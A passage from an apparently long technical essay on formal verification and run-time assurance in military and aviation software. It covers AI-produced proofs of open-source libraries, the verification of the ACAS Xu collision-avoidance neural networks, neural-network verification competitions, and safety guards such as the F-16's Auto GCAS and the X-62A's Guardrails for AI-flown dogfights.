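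AI has since taken over much of the labour. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the firm Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. For each test program, Claude proved that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

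These guarantees apply to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover concurrent programs, code loaded at run time or hardware malfunctions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

A program can satisfy the no-crash property and still be useless. For example, navigation software that always reported the same position would satisfy it. In one case, Claude proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's implementation of a compression format follows the published standard.

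Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, partly because experts had to study it to work out which properties it should have. Claude avoided this problem by turning existing tests into specifications, which makes proof practical for the older software in military systems, as long as simple properties are enough.

AI agents have also verified an operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a 1.6-million-line proof for xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor. The model error is more worrying because every proof that uses the model inherits it.

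RISC-V processors are easier to model than x86 processors, which are more complicated and far more common. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover an entire Linux program on x86.

Nobody has to read these enormous proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it does not matter if an AI model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. But a proof that nobody reads gives engineers little insight into the software. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) notes that people already don't fully understand the programs that coding agents write. A checked proof fills that gap only for the property it covers, while Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for certifying airliners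 needs engineers to understand the whole design.

### Proof in ordinary defence projects

In the third phase, HACMS researchers studied how to use their methods in other military systems, including small ground robots, self-driving kits for transport vehicles, networked weapons and satellites. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, so that contractors would have to learn to produce them. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the programme with a clause in a US defence law that directed the Pentagon to study the programme's tools, a much weaker step than requiring proofs in contracts.

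DARPA's later Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme tried to fit proof into the certification process that contractors already follow. In one project, a team from Honeywell, SRI International and the University of Washington had engineers write requirements in a restricted language that software can analyse. Bhatt, Ren and colleagues explain in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* that their tools check the requirements for gaps and conflicts, then against separately written properties. Other tools produce evidence at each later stage, down to the executable program, and the team intends the evidence to stay current as the design changes.

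Two requirements can each be reasonable but conflict when both apply. For example, a drone might be required to turn back 500 metres from the edge of its area, but forbidden to turn sharply while avoiding a missile. A model checker can find such conflicts before anyone writes code. The team tried its approach on the fail-safe system of a small drone and on a large defence avionics platform.

### Correct programs with wrong specifications

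A familiar objection to formal methods is that a program can correctly implement a wrong specification, such as the overly broad criteria that led a Patriot system to classify the Tornado as a missile. This objection matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the right specifications, models and assumptions.

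The objection is correct, but engineers can partly address it by choosing properties short enough for people to review. "The compiled program behaves like the source code", which is roughly what CompCert's designers proved, is easy to understand, whereas a full description of a correct kernel is long and hard to check. Engineers can also prove simple properties of a long specification. If seL4's specification had accidentally allowed one component to overwrite another in violation of the policy, the integrity proof would have failed.

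A specification can also be tested against the real behaviour it describes. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal specification of how Python behaves. To check that specification, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases. The equivalent check for the drone's geofence is to measure the drone's turns in real flight.

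Someone other than the programmer should write the specification, or at least review it. If one AI model writes both the program and the specification, a single misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still succeed. Knight and Leveson found the same problem of shared mistakes among programmers. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work sensibly in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. In the ARCOS project, AI can draft requirements, but engineers can review each one separately.

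Buyers also need to know what "formally verified" refers to. Keles complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use the phrase for many different things. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes verified software. By Symbolic Software's account, Cryspen accused it of bad faith before publishing a longer reply. Whoever is right, a contract for a weapon should name the exact property proved, the version of the code and the assumptions behind the proof.

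None of these remedies works well for perception. Nobody can write a formula for every arrangement of pixels that shows an ambulance, so engineers have no specification against which to prove a camera network correct. They have had more success with networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distances, angles and speeds used by the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

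## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network that avoids collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system advises the drone's remote pilot to turn. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the next generation of the alerting systems that large airliners carry. NASA's Ikhana drone has flown demonstrations of ACAS Xu.

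Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The designers set penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, modelled how the aircraft might move, and calculated in advance a score for every advisory in every situation on a large grid. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

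The resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The table has seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
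- the intruder's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude
- the previous advisory

There is one network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and produces five scores, one per advisory. It has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

The networks do not copy the table perfectly. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compressed the table of a simpler system, which gives climb and descent advice, into networks that chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Evidence that the table is safe therefore does not automatically apply to the networks. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that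 simulations cannot rule out a bad decision between the tested points.

### A property as a formula

One of the properties they checked is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the drone's (both in radians), and v₁ and v₂ the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. The property is:

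If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

The formula covers infinitely many situations. To prove it, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The solver either finds one or shows that none exists.

### Splitting the network into cases

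Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second. The unit follows a linear rule in either case, and solvers have handled linear rules efficiently for decades. Verification is difficult because it is not known in advance which case applies.

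A made-up network with two units shows how the proof works. Its input x is the distance to the intruder in kilometres. Its output y is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for turning. The network advises the action with the lower score, so it advises a turn when y is positive.

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 2 − x)

y = a + b

The property to prove is that y is positive for every x from 0 to 3. Looking at each unit separately is not enough. Both a and b range from 0 to 2, so for all these ranges show, y could be 0. Splitting each unit into its two cases settles the matter:

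| First unit | Second unit | Distances | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | x − 1, which is at least 1 |
| Inactive | Active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2 − x, which is at least 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None, because x cannot be both below 1 and above 2 | |

So y is always at least 1, and the network always advises a turn. Suppose retraining changes the second unit to max(0, 0.5 − x). The units are then both inactive for any x between 0.5 and 1. At x = 0.8 the output is 0, and the solver would return 0.8 as a counterexample.

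A network with n units has 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so about 2 × 10^90 cases, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting in practice. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear rules, without requiring each unit's output to equal max(0, z), then repairs the units whose outputs are wrong. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing each unit's range of possible values. In the example, if x had to lie between 2.5 and 3, the first unit would always be active and the second always inactive, so neither would need splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

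### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four on many networks and six on one network each. The times below are totals for all the networks on which the solver finished.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 |
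| Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 8 |
| Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample | 11 |
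| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 6 |

Altogether, Reluplex finished 166 of 171 checks in about ten days of computing, producing 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. General-purpose solvers could not have done this. On eight simpler test problems, the best of them solved three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each.

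The 35 counterexamples for the second property turned out to show acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the mistake was in the property. The counterexample for the eighth property showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

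A counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimated this for one of the networks that violate the second property. With inputs rounded to three decimal places, it counted at least 23,547 violations, where an ordinary solver would have returned one.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Even when proved, a property like this, which Julian and Kochenderfer call a "sanity check", may be little evidence that the network prevents collisions. In the formula above, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet. Researchers usually count an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near mid-air collision. The network can therefore give the required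 advice every time and still not prevent a near mid-air collision.

To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to follow the encounter from one second to the next, because the network's advice changes the drone's course, which changes the network's next inputs. The proof must therefore include a model of how both aircraft move, how quickly the pilot responds and how accurate the sensors are.

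Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the original 45 networks by working backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that led to the collision. They then repeated this step from the remaining positions. If eventually no positions remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If any remaining position is more than 60,760 feet away, where the system is not yet active, the drone can start from a safe distance and still collide.

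They made the task manageable by rounding the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. This limited the number of possible inputs, so they could run the network on each one without case splitting. When the proof failed, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding.

The original networks allowed collisions even though Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed each advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded version safe only when they restricted the drone's speed further.

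Julian and Kochenderfer had more success with two simplified systems of their own, one that advises on turns and one that advises on climbs and descents. They used solvers such as Reluplex to find every advisory the networks could give in each region of the input space, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. They proved both systems safe and showed that the proofs could allow for pilot delay and sensor error. When they allowed the aircraft a wider range of accelerations or turns, the guarantee eventually failed. A collision may still have been impossible, because the method deliberately overestimates what can happen. In some cases they restored the guarantee by modifying the system, for example by making it alert more readily.

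These proofs cover a narrow range of encounters. The analysis of the turning system assumes that the two aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and that the intruder turns by at most one degree per second. The analysis of the climbing system covers intruders in level flight. Such limits may be reasonable for predictable civil traffic, but a fighter can turn far faster than one degree per second. In military use, a monitor would have to check during flight that each encounter stays within these limits.

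### Ideal numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs usually assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. But computers round numbers, as the Patriot's clock error showed, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 at each step, and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. A proof that the total is always above 100.5 would be correct for exact numbers but would not hold for a computer that started with 100.

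Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. Engineers can allow for them by proving a stronger property, for example that "clear of conflict" scores worse than the best option by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Solvers make rounding errors too. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used ordinary computer arithmetic, checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 of its main steps and corrected it if it was too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. They reported that 35 of 36 networks violated the second property. The leading solvers in 2026 found violations in only 34 and proved the property for the other two, so at least one of the reported violations may have been a mistake. A false proof is much harder to detect than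 a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

Even checking a counterexample can be difficult. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one solver could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules gave full weight only to exact violations, judged by running the network with one fixed version of the software. In very close cases, the verdict can still depend on which software is chosen.

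### Larger networks

The annual competition shows how much solvers have improved since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, describes a competition with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 solvers and 30 sets. Three solvers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and most answers took only a few seconds. The property that Reluplex could not settle, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, turned out to be false. Part of the gain comes from running the calculations on graphics processors.

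AI is changing this work too. Developers used the coding agent Claude Code to create Vibecheck, one of the three solvers, in two months. Vibecheck came second overall and gave no wrong answers.

Results for image networks are more mixed. The table gives the best solver's result on each set:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
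| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but some of the properties tested on it allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, yet no solver proved any property of them.

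Only one solver, ACT, achieved the perfect score on vision transformers, and that result should be treated with some caution. The next best solver proved 123 of the 200 properties. The organisers of that set had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so a solver that wrongly reported a proof would seldom have been caught. On other sets, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as the proof assistant checked the seL4 proof, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

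Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one network trained for verification classified 83.5% correctly, but the solver could prove for only 66% that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if the photograph were changed very slightly. When the permitted changes were four times as large, the corresponding network classified 57% of the photographs correctly, and the solver could prove this for only 35%.

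### Why "this image shows a combatant" has no formula

For most image networks, the property in these competitions is robustness. An engineer takes one picture x₀, which people have already labelled, and a small number ε, and asks the solver to prove:

If every pixel value of x is within ε of the corresponding pixel value of x₀, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

This statement is precise and useful against an attacker who makes small changes to a picture. But it covers only pictures that are nearly identical to ones somebody has already labelled. A photograph of the same soldier taken from two steps to the left differs in almost every pixel, so it isn't covered. Robustness also doesn't require the network to be right in general, since a network that labelled every picture "civilian" would be perfectly robust.

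A commander needs the network to report a combatant only when the picture shows one. To write this property as a formula, engineers would have to define the set of all pictures that show a combatant. The equivalent step was easy for ACAS Xu because "close, directly ahead and approaching" translates directly into limits on the network's inputs, but no limit on the brightness of a pixel corresponds to a uniform or a weapon. A rule that sorted every picture correctly could replace the network.

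One way around this is to describe the scene instead of the picture. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They joined the two networks, so that the combination had four simple inputs and the property could refer to position again. In the 2026 competition, several solvers proved 59 of the 60 properties in this set and found a counterexample to the other. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so if it never draws the aircraft's own shadow, which confused TaxiNet, they don't cover that case. A generator for combatants would have to produce every kind of clothing, posture, weapon and disguise, and an enemy would look for one it had missed.

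Even with a perfect generator, appearance alone would not always determine whether someone is a lawful target. A soldier lying beside a rifle may be taking aim or too badly wounded to fight, and the two pictures could be identical. If so, no function of the pixels gives the right answer for both. The legal rules are also not yet in a form that a solver can use. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that engineers could not yet turn even written technical standards into formal specifications that tools can check, and the law on who may be attacked relies much more on judgement.

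Engineers can still use methods like those of the HACMS programme to prove that the weapon never fires at anyone the network has labelled a civilian, but the proof would hold even if the labels were wrong.

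## Automatic ground-collision avoidance and the AI-flown X-62A

Researchers tried to prove that the ACAS Xu neural networks make safe decisions. Engineers can also leave a network unproven and add a simpler system that takes over before the network does harm. The US Air Force flies two well-known examples. One stops F-16 pilots from flying into the ground, and the other protects the X-62A, a test aircraft that learned controllers have flown in mock dogfights.

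### The Simplex design

Both are versions of a design called Simplex, which *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions. A simple, trusted backup can do little except keep the system safe, and a switch hands control to it while it can still recover. Engineers also call this design run-time assurance.

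The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Take a small drone that flies at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, with a level turn at 45 degrees of bank as its backup. In such a turn, part of the wings' lift supports the drone's weight and the rest pulls it round. The radius is

R = v² / (g tan φ),

where v is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Here R is 50² / 9.81, or about 255 metres, and the drone gets that much closer to the edge before it is flying parallel to it. If switching and rolling into the turn take one second, the drone first covers another 50 metres. Its position may also be wrong by 20 metres. The guard must therefore act about 325 metres from the edge.

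That distance changes with the conditions:

| Case | Turn radius (metres) | Guard must act at (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 255 | 325 |
| Bank of 60 degrees | 147 | 217 |
| Speed of 100 m/s | 1,019 | 1,139 |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s | 255, relative to the air | 420 |

A steeper turn lets the guard trigger later, but the wings then have to carry twice the drone's weight, and a slow drone might stall. In a tailwind, the drone keeps drifting towards the edge even after its nose is parallel to it. A fixed trigger at 325 metres would be too late in the last two cases, so a good guard keeps recalculating the distance.

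The industry standard for this design is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to aircraft in general in 2021. It describes how a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can limit the behavior of functions that are too complex to certify by conventional means. A manufacturer that follows the standard still has to show that its own monitor acts in time.

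### What engineers have to prove

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, set out the mathematics for aircraft. Let x be the aircraft's state, which includes its position, speed and bank angle. Let h(x) be its margin from the nearest limit, which is negative once the aircraft has crossed it. Let b(t, x) be the state that the aircraft reaches if the backup flies it for t seconds, starting from x. Finally, let B be a set of states within the limits where the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The recoverable states are then

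S = {x : h(b(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and b(T, x) is in B}.

In other words, if the backup took over now, the aircraft would stay within its limits and reach a safe condition within T seconds.

For a simple switch, engineers have to prove two things:

- Once the aircraft is in B, the backup never takes it out.
- Whenever the switch leaves the complex controller in charge, nothing that the controller can command before the next check takes the aircraft out of S.

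If both hold and the flight starts in S, the aircraft never crosses a limit. The proof is by induction, like the one for seL4, and holds whatever the untrusted software does, provided that software cannot tamper with the switch or the backup. seL4's partitions are meant to prevent such tampering.

Choosing B takes some care. Singletary and colleagues used a 180-degree turn as the backup, which leaves the aircraft flying away from the boundary and is enough when there is only one boundary. In a closed area, the drone would eventually reach the opposite edge, so its backup should end with the drone circling. Circling needs more than 500 metres of clear space and can continue only until the fuel runs out.

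The team tested its guard, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024, in five flights with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βm).

Here m is the smallest margin along the predicted recovery path, and β is a setting the designers choose. With an invented β of 0.02 per metre, the backup has 14% of the control when the margin is 100 metres and 82% when it is 10 metres. At zero margin, the backup has full control.

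In all 14 tests, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, although every command Guardrails issued stayed within that limit. The mathematical model represents the controls as a simple delay, but the real controls respond in a more complicated way. The model also treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. These overshoots were harmless, and the designers could remove them by adding a margin.

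The guardrails also intervened well before the jet reached the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. More forceful guardrails would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Pilots can lose consciousness under high g-forces, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in late 2014.

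The software uses the jet's position and motion, a digital terrain map and a model of the jet's performance to continually predict the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control without any action from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The simplified flight equations in Singletary and colleagues' paper give an idea of the heights involved. A jet that dives at an angle γ with its wings level, and pulls n g at constant speed v, loses

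(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

in height before it is level. At 250 metres per second and 5 g, that is about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, each second of delay costs another 217 metres.

A system that pulled up too readily would annoy pilots, who would then switch it off. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the priorities of Auto GCAS are therefore, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere and to avoid the ground, and it does nothing when it cannot determine that acting would help. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements under each of the first two. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery or turn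 the system off.

Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes the ideal as a "last second" manoeuvre, in which the recovery path approaches a buffer above the ground without entering it. Waiting also helps the system distinguish a mistake from a deliberate low pass. A pilot who means to pull up will normally have done so by then, so if the jet is still diving, something is probably wrong.

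Waiting leaves no time for a second opinion. Early test pilots insisted on being able to override the system at any moment. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes a member of the test team who found that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude during a 0.3-second override. In the 60-degree dive above, a 0.3-second delay alone loses about 210 feet, and pushing the stick the wrong way also makes the dive steeper.

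Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were a random sample of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 activations. Test pilots set up the dives, so real emergencies may be harder. But even a system that failed once in 560 activations would prevent nearly all the crashes it activated to avoid.

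The latest published count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes it to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was speaking about a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers next to plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be several years old. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with saves in all three, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

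A count of saves also leaves out the failures. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system have had no crash of this kind since its introduction. Even if that is right, the system offers no protection when its rules keep it from activating, or to jets that don't have it. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, before Taiwan's fleet had received the system. Taiwan then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation. New flight-control software arrived in July, and testing was still under way in October.

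The rule about failed subsystems has a drawback in war. According to Lockheed Martin, Auto GCAS relies on precise navigation as well as the terrain map. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the jet's other sensors cannot track its position well enough, the safe option is for the system to do nothing. The pilot would then lose its protection while busy with a navigation failure and more likely to lose track of the ground.

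### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A reverses the F-16's arrangement, in which software backs up a human pilot. Also known as VISTA, it is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test experimental flight controls. According to Calspan, a contractor on the aircraft, the test software runs alongside the original flight computer instead of replacing it, and either the aircraft or a safety pilot can disengage the test software.

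AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The Pentagon counted 21 test flights up to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

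No conventional approval process could have kept up with that pace. The team could work that fast because the safety argument did not depend on the AI. The X-62A's "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that when the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, said that every test flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

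The test rules added further margins. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a contractor's account, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The altitude rule gives the safety pilot time, because a jet that entered the earlier example's 60-degree dive at 10,000 feet above the ground would have about ten seconds before it had to pull up.

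The distance rule leaves a pilot much less time to react. Kohler writes that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds and break the 1,000-foot limit in under 0.6 seconds. A pilot could hardly notice a sudden wrong turn and correct it in that time. The team reduced this risk by planning the encounters and building up from defensive manoeuvres to flying nose to nose.

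The safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the earlier flights or show how often the automatic trips acted. It is also weak evidence about any one version of the AI, since few versions can have flown more than once or twice.

Most of the published developments since then date from 2026:

- **Upgrade:** The Test Pilot School began fitting the X-62A with a new radar, other sensors and more computing power. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, described the plans in December 2025.
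- **Missile evasion:** In February 2026, Lockheed Martin reported that an AI system trained in simulation had flown manoeuvres to evade missiles on the X-62A.
- **Interception:** In April, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* counts 27 interceptions over eight flights.
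- **Safety rules:** In a parallel campaign, the school tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.
- **Other F-16s:** In July, the Air Force and DARPA flew the first F-16 from a separate project called VENOM. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that its pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the conversion left the jet's core software alone.

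In all these aircraft, the last backup is a pilot in the cockpit, who can respond to problems that nobody thought to include among the 200 limits. The X-62A's safety record therefore doesn't carry over to the uncrewed fighters now in production, whose backup has to be automatic or depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

### Redundancy, and what training can do to it

A Simplex design is a form of heterogeneous redundancy, because the controller and the backup use different methods to keep the aircraft safe. Unlike the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment, they don't vote. The guard always wins, so the design needs no third channel to settle disagreements. For the aircraft to cross a limit, the controller has to create a dangerous situation and the guard has to fail in it:

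crossings per flight ≈ dangerous situations per flight × probability that the guard fails on demand.

Suppose the controller heads for the boundary on one flight in 100 and the guard fails on one demand in 10,000. The drone then crosses the boundary about once in a million flights. Testers could not confirm that figure directly, but they can test the guard without waiting for the controller to make a mistake. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical test of a formation-flying neural network, proposes separate flights in which a scripted controller triggers the guard.

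The multiplication is valid only if the guard's failure rate applies to the situations that this controller creates. If the controller heads for the boundary because its satellite position is wrong, a guard that uses the same position will let it continue. A scripted test with a working receiver would never reveal this failure. The guard therefore needs its own position source, or at least a larger margin whenever the sources disagree.

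Training can also change how often the guard has to intervene. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained this way flew a simulated X-62A. It only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, so avoiding other aircraft depended entirely on the guard.

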